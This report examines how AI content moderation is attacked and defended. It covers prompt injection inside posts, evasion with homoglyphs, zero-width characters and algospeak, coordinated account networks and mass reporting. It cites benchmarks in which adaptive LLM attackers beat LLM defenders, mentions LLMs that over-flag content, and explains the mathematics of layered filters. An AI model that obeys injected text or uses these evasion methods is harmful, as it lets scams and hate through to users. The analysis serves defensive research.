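# Defending AI content moderation against coordinated networks and prompt injection

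## How AI moderation works and how it is attacked

Content moderation means deciding which posts, adverts and accounts may stay on an online platform, and removing or hiding the rest. Each platform writes its own rules and must apply them to far more material than people could read. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the output of Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter. Software therefore makes most of the decisions. An AI moderator is any automated system that decides, or helps decide, whether content or an account breaks a platform's rules. Some AI moderators are classifiers, which are models trained to give an input a label or score, such as "hateful" with probability 0.8. Others are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. These LLM moderators receive a written policy together with a piece of content and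 return a judgment.

Spammers, fraudsters, harassment groups and state propagandists have reasons to defeat these systems. Their options depend on which parts of the process they can reach from outside.

### One post through the pipeline

Companies arrange their moderation pipelines differently, but *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a common order: small, fast models screen all posts, LLMs handle the ambiguous cases that those models judge poorly, and people handle review and appeals. Big platforms use the small models first because running a large model on every post is too slow and too expensive.

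Before any model processes a post, the platform can compute a hash of its image, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hashes of material it has already banned. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so the system treats two images as the same if their hashes differ by less than a set amount. The poster can alter the file until the difference exceeds that amount, or make a new image that matches nothing on the list. The poster normally has no access to the list itself.

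Next, a classifier scores the post, for example 0.7 for "scam". Its inputs may include the caption, the image, and facts about the account such as its age and how often it posts. An outsider can influence all of these, though building up an account's history takes time. Outsiders can't see the classifier's internal numbers, but anyone can post variants and see which ones stay up.

The platform uses thresholds to decide what to do with each score. For example, it might remove posts that score 0.95 or higher, leave up those below 0.5, and send the rest for closer review. The outsider doesn't set either threshold but can get clues about both by posting repeatedly. The scam post scores 0.7, so it goes to the LLM moderator.

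To check a post for fraud, the platform's software gives the model a prompt containing the written fraud policy, directions on how to answer, the post, and sometimes the surrounding comments. The model returns a label and often a reason. Because the prompt includes the post, an outsider has written part of the text that instructs the model.

Cases that are still unclear, or where the stakes are high, go to a human reviewer. Outsiders can influence this step through the number of reports they file as well as through content, because user reports help fill the queue. In January 2025 Meta refocused its automated systems on severe violations and, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, began reviewing lesser ones only when users reported them. Kath and colleagues describe LLMs that summarise long threads and video transcripts for reviewers, so an attacker's text can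 also reach the reviewer through the model's summary.

Finally, the poster can appeal. They write the appeal, choose when to send it and may have many accounts to send it from. Appeals do correct real mistakes. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million of them, about one in 21, after further review. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderating LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, so anyone who can sway appeals has some slow influence over the next model.

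### Error rates and the threshold

Three numbers describe how well a moderator does on ordinary traffic. The true positive rate is the share of violating items the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules.

The figures below are invented and describe 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They change as real figures do when a platform moves a single threshold on the same classifier.

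| Flag posts scoring at least | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 990 | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 400 | 99 | 60% | 0.1% | 86% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 prevents 4,851 permitted posts from being flagged but lets through 350 more violations. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier. Precision also depends on how rare violations are. If only 100 of the 100,000 posts broke the rules, the middle setting would still catch 80% of them and flag 1% of permitted posts, but precision would drop from 45% to about 7%.

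The numbers also show why platforms use two thresholds. If posts scoring 0.95 or higher are removed and those scoring between 0.5 and 0.95 go to the LLM moderator, the LLM receives 5,201 of the 100,000 posts, and about 93% of those are innocent. These posts are hard to judge, so a moderator that flags whenever it is in doubt would wrongly flag many innocent ones.

An LLM moderator can be biased toward flagging too much or too little even when nobody has set a numerical threshold. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models tuned to follow instructions, labelled too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had further training on human preferences, labelled too much. All four models are old, but the direction of the bias held across several datasets and prompts, which suggests that a platform has to measure the bias of whichever model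 it adopts.

The threshold determines how much an attacker must change a post's score. A scam post that scores 0.97 needs only a slight change to escape automatic removal at 0.95, but would have to lose nearly half its score to avoid further review at 0.5. A low threshold makes it harder to get banned content through but easier to get someone else's permitted post taken down, because more innocent posts already score close to the threshold.

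Published figures are easy to misread without these distinctions. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, precision averages around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Both claims can be true because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of enforcement actions. In the bottom row of the table, wrongly flagged posts are also just under 0.1% of all posts, but they are 14% of flagged posts. Even a small percentage is a large number of posts at Meta's scale, since 0.1% of every hundred billion items is 100 million.

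Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people label samples of the content it has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties. Because this procedure cannot reveal violations the system didn't act on, Meta also relies on prevalence, its estimate of how much of what users view breaks the rules. It says it is starting to use AI tools to help measure prevalence too. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, a successful attack will make the statistics look better, because the violating content will be counted as acceptable.

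### Why a post can give orders to an LLM moderator

A classifier learns its rule during training and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It applies the same arithmetic to every input. If a post contains a sentence asking for approval, the classifier processes that sentence like the rest of the text. The added words may change the score, and an attacker may include them for that reason, but the classifier has no component for carrying out requests.

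Each time an LLM moderator reviews a post, it receives the policy, the platform's directions and the post as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it generates an answer from the whole sequence. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions that appear there. The platform can mark where the policy ends and the post begins, but the model has only learned to treat the two differently and may not always do so. If a post contains text written as an instruction, the model may give that text weight that only the policy should have.

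The weakness comes from the same property that makes LLM moderators attractive, which is that a platform can change their rules by editing a paragraph. Changing a classifier's rule requires collecting and labeling new examples, often thousands, and retraining the model.

Forcing an LLM to answer with one word or one number does not remove the problem, because this limits the form of the answer but not what influences it. The problem depends on whether the model takes its rules from the same stream of text as the content. A language model retrained to output only a score, with no policy in its input, behaves much more like a classifier, although it may keep some of its tendency to follow instructions.

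Disguised content can still get past both kinds of system. A classifier will miss a slang term that wasn't in its training data. An LLM moderator will probably recognize more slang and use more context, but it can still classify a hateful joke as an ordinary one.

### What attackers want and how they get it

People attack moderation to get banned content through, get permitted content removed, or keep a network of accounts active. Pushing a moderator to pass violating content is called whitewashing, and pushing it to punish permitted content is called smearing.

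*Evasion* means changing content so that it keeps its meaning for people but receives a harmless label. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, gave examples in a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They include an emoji that stands for a group of people because its name sounds like the group's, wordplay across two languages, and disclaimers that present an attack as humour. CyberWell also pointed to places outside the main text that a moderator may not check, such as usernames, comments and audio.

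*Prompt injection* is text inside the content under review that the model treats as an instruction. It can appear anywhere the model reads, including within an image. It is not always clearly distinct from evasion. A line that calls a post satire makes a claim about the post, which a competent moderator should weigh and may reject, while a line that directs the model to return a particular verdict is an attempt to replace the policy. Some attacks will combine the two, and a defender who filters only for commands will miss those disguised as context.

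*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* is activity by accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. In late 2025, Meta disrupted an Iranian operation that it described as having two tiers: "creator" personas, including fake political scientists, and "amplifier" accounts that spread their material. The accounts criticised Israel and US foreign policy, as many real people do every day. A moderator that judged each post separately could have correctly approved most of them, because the deception was about who was speaking and how many people were involved. Detecting that requires evidence from across accounts.

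The remaining methods of attack are reports and appeals, which require no technical skill. A group can report the same target from many accounts, repeatedly sending the target's posts to review until a human or machine reviewer makes a mistake.

| Goal | Evasion | Prompt injection | Coordination | Reports and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get banned content through | Coded words, altered images, misleading disclaimers | Text in the post directs the LLM moderator to pass it | Many accounts post variants, and one survivor may be enough | Appeals win back posts that the platform rightly removed |
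| Get permitted content removed | Little direct use, since the attacker does not write the target's post | Text in a comment or a report reaches the model alongside the target's post | Reports seem to come from unconnected people | Mass false reporting |
| Keep a network of accounts alive | Varied wording and profile pictures hide the accounts' common origin | Text in profile fields, where an LLM reviews accounts | Activity spread thinly, so that no single account stands out | Appeals against account bans |

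An attacker who wants to smear another user by prompt injection cannot edit that user's post, so the injection has to go in other text in the LLM moderator's prompt. This is possible if the platform includes the comments under a post or the note a user typed when reporting it. Leaving these out prevents the attack, but the moderator often needs that context to tell a threat from a joke.

### How far platforms had moved by late 2026

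Automated removal was routine before LLMs were used in moderation. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The automated share was about 87% two quarters earlier, though the two figures are comparable only if TikTok counted the same way in both periods. Neither figure measures how much of the work LLMs do.

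Meta's shift is better documented. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on LLMs. Meta said that in early tests the systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), no model would take over enforcement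 until it had consistently outperformed the existing systems in testing.

Meta also considers the new systems well suited to areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. One argument for this is that editing an LLM's policy can adapt it to a new tactic within hours. But an LLM can also follow instructions written in a post, and the adversarial actors in these areas have the most to gain from writing them.

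The rollout went faster than "the next few years" might suggest. Both heise online and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relay a Financial Times report from June 2026 that LLMs had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. (The Decoder dates the replacement of that first half to 2025; heise online gives no date.) The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff, which is a different and larger claim than replacing 90% of review tasks for certain content. Meta had also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Switching models can invalidate earlier security testing, because an injection that failed against one model may work against another.

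Some gains appear in public statistics. Meta credits LLMs with lowering the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked for public comments on LLM moderation, as part of research for which Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new system. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the possible benefits: fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, enforcement at a scale that classifiers and human reviewers cannot reach, less psychological harm to reviewers, and better moderation in languages with little training data. The risks it lists are bias, hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact), trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and doubt about whether the system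 would protect human rights in a crisis. It does not list deliberate manipulation of the model, although the Board does ask how to test and audit such systems. In March the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, had urged Meta in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish the results of its red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults.

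Meta's staff were less hopeful in complaints that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026 and Harrison Dupré (2026) summarised two days later in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees said that the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one insider who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found that they no longer existed. Users found it harder to get errors corrected. Meta rejected the criticism and cited its latest tests, in which the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

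Both accounts could be accurate, because the employees gave no error counts and an average can improve while results in particular languages get worse. Meta's older algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, according to leaked company documents cited by the digital-rights group EFF. A 13% improvement over human reviewers is also weak evidence of how a system will handle an opponent who is trying to cause mistakes, since that person will keep sending whichever kind of post the system gets wrong.

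## How large the attacker's advantage is

Security specialists often say that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to close them all. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attack succeeds if every step along any one path works. In moderation, this would mean that someone with enough accounts can always eventually get a banned post through. The claim is right about repeated attempts, but it leaves out the resources those attempts take and how much they reveal about the attacker.

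### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get a post past a moderator succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of fooling the moderator, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. For any small p, the attacker needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance and 3/p for 95%. If the moderator becomes ten times harder to fool, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may stop a person posting by hand but is little trouble for a program.

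The miss rate on ordinary traffic is a poor estimate of p for someone who is trying to fool the moderator. Independence is also a strong assumption. If someone sends an identical post to the same classifier 100 times, it will normally get the same score 100 times, so n should only count attempts that differ in a way that could matter. (An LLM moderator may answer differently when it receives the same post twice, in which case even an exact repeat is worth something to the attacker.)

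An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attacker has a 1% chance on each attempt, or that one attacker in 100 knows a trick that always works and the other 99 always fail. After 100 attempts each, about 63 of the 100 attackers would have succeeded in the first case, but only one in the second. Testing each attack once can't distinguish between these cases.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that mass cyberattacks today tend to succeed or fail together because worms and botnets repeat one technique. AI could change this by making each attempt different, which is the case where the formula applies.

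### Attackers who learn from failure

An attacker who studies each rejection should do better than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests this in a benchmark for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. One LLM, the attacker, writes text that a second LLM, the defender, has to process as part of a job. In one of the 21 tasks, the defender decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker controls the author's reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender rates the safety of an email the attacker wrote. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as an LLM moderator might with each new post.

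Three models took both roles, for a total of 945 contests. The last column below applies the formula to the first-round success rate.

| Rounds allowed | Contests the attacker won | Attack success rate | Rate expected from independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 4.7% |

The last column is rough because it is based on only three first-round wins. The figure for 15 rounds could plausibly be as high as 13%, so the table alone doesn't prove that learning helped. A separate experiment on three of the tasks provides better evidence. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't won none of 36, with 15 attempts allowed in both cases. The samples are small, and the true win rate without that history could be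 nearly 10%, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

The 15-round success rate was 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3–19.0%, which they later revised. All three models are now several releases old, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between one round and 15. The success rate was also still rising at round 15, and a real attacker could keep going.

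Averages over tasks are of limited use to a defender because a model's vulnerability varies by task. In a follow-up with Opus as the attacker, Gemini accepted the paper it should have rejected in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. When the models had to protect a password left over from another user's session, Opus lost 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 lost 14 and Gemini lost 12. A platform needs to know p for its own policy and prompt, and an attacker will look for the policy where p is highest.

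The design of the system around the model matters too. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team used the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and contests were limited to ten rounds. Attackers won 5.7% of contests against the strongest defence and 32.2% against the weakest. Teams with better security did not do noticeably worse on ordinary requests, though the organisers measured this on different tasks and possibly different versions of the defences.

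Letting the defender remember earlier rounds also helped. In a test on three tasks, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54, and to 8 of 54 when the attacker had instructions suited to a continuing conversation. A platform might get some of this benefit by showing its moderator similar posts it recently rejected. Showing the moderator the account's history would do little against someone who uses a new account for each attempt.

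A person attacking a real platform usually learns less from each attempt than these attackers, who received the defender's full reply. That person may find out only whether their post stayed up.

### What extra layers buy

Adding a second filter can greatly reduce p, the chance that an attack gets through. The share of attacks that pass both filters is the share that pass the first, multiplied by the share of those that also pass the second. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, 0.25% get through. If half of what passes the first also passes the second, 2.5% get through. An attacker who wants an even chance of at least one success needs 14 attempts against a single filter, 28 against two with shared errors, and 277 against two with independent errors.

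Lohn extends the calculation to any number of layers. If each of k independent layers misses a share m of attacks, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − m^k)^n. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by 1/m, so several weak layers can form a strong defence. In one of his examples, ten layers that each miss 43% of attacks keep the chance of any success in five attempts to about 0.1%. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts would take 17 more layers.

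A platform couldn't add 17 layers in practice, because each one would also wrongly flag some permitted posts. If 27 independent filters each wrongly flagged 1% of permitted posts, and a single flag were enough for removal, the platform would remove about 24% of all permitted posts.

Platforms avoid this by letting a later stage overrule an earlier one, but then the protection from each stage no longer multiplies. If an LLM moderator can approve posts that the classifier was unsure about, the attacker only has to lower the classifier's score enough to reach the LLM and then fool the LLM. A stage counts as a full layer in Lohn's formula only if it can block a post on its own.

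The other problem is that filters can make the same errors. Suppose half of the posts that pass one filter also pass the next because neither reads text inside videos. Adding a third and fourth filter that can't read it either won't reduce the 2.5%. Models trained on the same labelled examples may have similar gaps, and so may models that depend on the same transcript.

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap, but how much is hard to predict. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences without letting the attacker adapt. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and in 12% on the other two models. That 12% is an average of very unequal rates. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as they beat GPT-5.4 again, while sequences that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. On these tasks,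 a platform already using GPT-5.4 would have gained little by adding Gemini, while one using Gemini would have gained a lot by adding GPT-5.4.

Layers also protect less if the attacker can tell which one stopped a post. Lohn considers an attacker who keeps trying to beat each layer and, after succeeding once, can get past that layer from then on. With k layers that each miss a fraction m of attempts, this takes k(1 − m)/m failed attempts on average, so another layer adds to the work instead of multiplying it. With two layers that each miss 5%, the attacker fails about 38 times before getting through, compared with roughly 400 attempts if the layers are independent and the attacker can't tell which one stopped a post. Timing alone could reveal the layer, for instance if a platform blocks known images during upload but takes several minutes to remove what its LLM rejects.

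### Why no filter is perfect

Repeated attempts would be useless if p were zero. Researchers have broken many published defences by adapting their attacks, and there are mathematical arguments that some attacks will always remain.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered filters that check a chatbot's output. Any answer that the filter permits is, under some code, the encrypted form of a forbidden one, and a capable model can encrypt its answers if the user asks it to. Because the filter cannot determine which codes the user can read, it would have to block every answer to block everything that the user might be able to decode into forbidden content.

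The proof requires a model that can apply the code and a reader who can reverse it. Members of a closed group could meet the second condition on a social platform by posting text that only they can decode. A scam has to be readable by strangers, and the platform can give its moderator whatever those strangers see. Coded slang falls between these cases because it is hard to moderate while few people know it but becomes easier for the platform to learn as it spreads.

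Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that this does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Even if it did, it would matter mainly for posts that contain code or elaborate instructions.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that screen prompts before a more powerful model reads them. Platforms that put small classifiers in front of an LLM moderator have a similar setup. The attacker in the paper hides an instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt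 from an innocent one.

This theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough for malicious ones to hide among. More importantly, it proves only that some model has the weakness. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves such puzzles, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove a similar theorem for filters that check a model's output, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. That theorem also relies on a specially constructed model, and on a standard of harm chosen to fit that model.

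Neither paper shows that attacks on real moderators must be easy. The attack is easy in Ball and colleagues' construction because the model already has a routine for solving the puzzle. An ordinary LLM moderator has no such routine, so an attacker still has to search for something that works, and the theorems give no estimate of how long the search takes. They rule out a guarantee that nothing will get through, but a filter without that guarantee can still make each success hard to achieve. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

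### Choosing which gaps to close

A defender who can't close every gap has to choose which to close. Much of the economics of this choice goes back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which studies goods that a community provides together. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the total, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer found that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. This is mildly encouraging for a platform whose teams each guard one part of the system, as long as each team knows that the whole system depends on its part.

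The defender does worse against an opponent who can choose where to strike. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) modelled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and its best choice is sometimes to give up without fighting. An AI moderator has many fronts to defend, since each language, file format and policy may have its own weaknesses.

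In Clark and Konrad's model, the defender can lose everything by losing on a single front. Most moderation failures are less final, and the platform can repair the gap afterwards. Böhme and Moore (2010) analysed that situation in a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender faces 25 possible attacks and can only estimate what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack if it is profitable. In each round the defender can add protection, including against the attack just used.

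Under moderate uncertainty, a defender that must choose all its defences at the start buys 12, while one that can add more later starts with nine. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but its return on security spending is 53% instead of 31%, because it wastes less on defending against attacks that nobody would have tried. Under high uncertainty, a defender that must choose everything at the start buys no defences and suffers an attack in every round, while one that can add more later starts with seven and suffers attacks in about 16% of rounds.

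Böhme and Moore give card fraud in Britain as a real example. After banks introduced PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases without the physical card, and losses from those purchases far exceeded the banks' forecasts. The banks had little way of knowing where the fraud would go until they had closed the easiest route.

Waiting like this makes sense only when the defender can absorb each loss. In Böhme and Moore's figures, an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. A platform can reasonably wait for a new spam wording to appear before defending against it, but it needs its defences against a livestreamed killing in place beforehand. Böhme and Moore also point out that the model includes only the defender's own losses. Most of the harm from a scam advert falls on the people it defrauds, so the platform will have reason to wait longer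 than is good for its users.

### The price of a delivered post

If every attempt uses up an account that costs c, an attacker needs 1/p accounts on average for one success and spends c/p. If the same method then works for N posts, the expected cost per delivered post is

c/(pN)

The formula covers only the accounts used to find the method. If each later post also needs a new account, the cost per post can't fall below c.

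The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index measures part of c by tracking what vendors charge for the text-message verification needed to open an account on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, and rules there require photo identification. The table combines these prices with invented values of p and sets N = 100.

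| Account price | p | Cost of first success (c/p) | Cost per post over 100 posts (c/(pN)) | The same, with a new account for every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK) | 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| $0.26 (US) | 1% | $26 | $0.26 | $0.52 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | 1% | $493 | $4.93 | $9.81 |
| $0.26 (US) | 0.1% | $260 | $2.60 | $2.86 |

Reusing a method greatly lowers the attacker's cost per post. An attacker who can use a method 100 times pays less per post at p = 0.1% than one who can use it only once pays at p = 1%. A platform that can't reduce p any further can still raise the attacker's costs by finding and blocking successful methods sooner.

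Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide averages were $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". That is fair for the verification step on most platforms. But when the researchers bought US Facebook verifications as a test, only 21% worked from one large vendor, compared with more than 90% from another. At 21%, a working account costs nearly five times the listed price. The index also leaves out the work of giving an account a believable history and the cost of disguising where its traffic comes from. If a platform gives new accounts little reach, these omitted costs may make up most of c.

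Demand and regulation also affect prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register accounts in one country and use them in another. Making SIM cards harder to get may therefore protect a country's users on those platforms less than the price differences suggest.

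Whether a given cost deters an attacker depends on what a delivered post is worth. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that a criminal working for money must gain more than he spends on the average attack, counting failures. It uses this to explain why most internet users escape harm despite weak security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly argues that someone who attacks a whole population faces everyone's combined defences, and that a trick that opens an occasional bank account can still lose money overall.

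Part of this argument fails for platforms. It depends on potential victims greatly outnumbering attackers, so that most never face a determined attacker, but a large platform is a single target that every attacker can try. The need for profit still limits spammers and fraudsters, but a government that runs a propaganda network may be willing to lose money on it.

Mass attackers have also tended to be slow to adopt new methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that because developing an attack takes a lot of initial effort, attackers rely on one weakness per version of a program, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and delay adopting others. Data on large numbers of observed attacks supported these predictions. LLMs have probably reduced this effort for text-based attacks. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a contest of up to 15 rounds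 took less than seven minutes on average, with no person involved.

### What a network gives away

Every additional account and attempt is also something for the defender to find. Richard Bejtlich made this argument about computer intrusions in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (TaoSecurity, 2009). In what he calls the intruder's dilemma, the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding, and a bigger intrusion leaves more signs.

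The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. Suppose a network has 500 accounts, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing its connection to the others, perhaps because an operator once logged in to two of them from the same device. The chance that at least one account reveals the connection is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^500, or 92%. With 50 accounts it would be 22%. An operator who spreads activity thinly so that no single account stands out needs more accounts, which raises the chance of a mistake. Mistakes also accumulate over time. Bejtlich says in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) that intruders generally cannot stay perfectly hidden forever.

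The 92% rests on assumptions as generous as those behind the attacker's 63%. The accounts' mistakes have to be independent, but if one program runs all 500, it may hide every link between them or expose them all at once. The platform also has to collect the relevant evidence, and Bejtlich accepts that detection depends on how much the defender can see. Finally, the trace has to be rare among innocent people. If it appears on 0.5% of the network's accounts and 0.01% of ten million ordinary ones, the platform will find about 1,000 innocent accounts, perhaps belonging to families who share a device, and only two or three from the network. A single trace is therefore enough to begin an investigation, but only occasionally enough to justify removing an account.

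A simple model can combine both sides' arguments. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and independently exposes the network with probability d, and exposure ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being exposed is about p/(p + d). With p = 1% and d = 0.5%, that chance is two in three. The platform can reduce it to one in three either by raising d to 2% or by cutting p to 0.25%.

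An attacker who needs ten successes before exposure is in a much weaker position. At the original values of p and d, the chance is only 1.7% if each success requires a fresh search. It rises to 64% if the first successful method keeps working for the next nine posts, because those posts risk exposure but not rejection. The defender's advantage over a lasting campaign therefore depends heavily on noticing and closing a working bypass.

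Detection also has a large effect in Lohn's more elaborate model. In it, 100,000 attackers each learn to defeat 15 defences one by one, needing about 20 attempts per defence and facing a 5% risk of detection on each attempt. The chance that any of them gets through undetected is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only doubles the chance. The model assumes that the defender repairs every broken defence after detecting an attacker and that attackers don't share what they learn. People who sell methods for evading moderation would violate the second assumption.

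The case that attackers have the advantage is strongest when they need only one success and lose little if they are exposed. A fraudster who posts an advert from a ten-cent account may have the victims' money before anyone connects that account to the fraudster's other accounts. Bejtlich observes that short intrusions are harder to detect but do less damage. A short fraud of this kind is also harder to detect, but it doesn't do less damage. Defenders have their strongest case against an operation that needs time to build an audience. In the Iranian network that Meta disrupted, the operators could have replaced an amplifier account cheaply, but they would have needed much longer to rebuild a fake political scientist with a following.

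## Closing gaps between what people see and what classifiers read

An attack is most likely to succeed when people can understand a post but the classifier can't. Platforms can narrow most of these gaps, but each method also catches some people who write unusually for innocent reasons.

### Where the gaps come from

A reader sees a rendered page, while a text model receives a sequence of tokens. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike have different codes, so swapping them changes the tokens but not how the page looks. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, can break up a word for the model without changing what the reader sees. Conversely, colour, emphasis and position guide a reader's eye but are often missing from the tokens.

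Training data also lag behind new slang. "Algospeak" is language altered so that people will understand it but automated moderation won't. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured how far those two aims conflict. They disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and at five strengths, then asked seven LLMs to spot the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements once they contained an average of 2.7 code words or 4.4 paraphrased words. But a single code word cut its correct reconstructions to 40%. One kind of misspelling had little effect on either task, and the model still flagged over 80% of those statements at the greatest strength. Because models stood in for readers, the experiment couldn't measure how well a community that already knows a code would understand it.

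Coverage of languages and dialects is uneven too. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it. Chinese has a different problem, since writers can disguise a character by splitting it into its components or building it from similar shapes in other scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts disguised this way. When a model had judged the original post correctly, it judged the disguised version correctly only 75.7% of the time. Misses rose by 6.1 percentage points and wrongful flags by 4.7. People shown the altered characters one at a time identified 99% of them.

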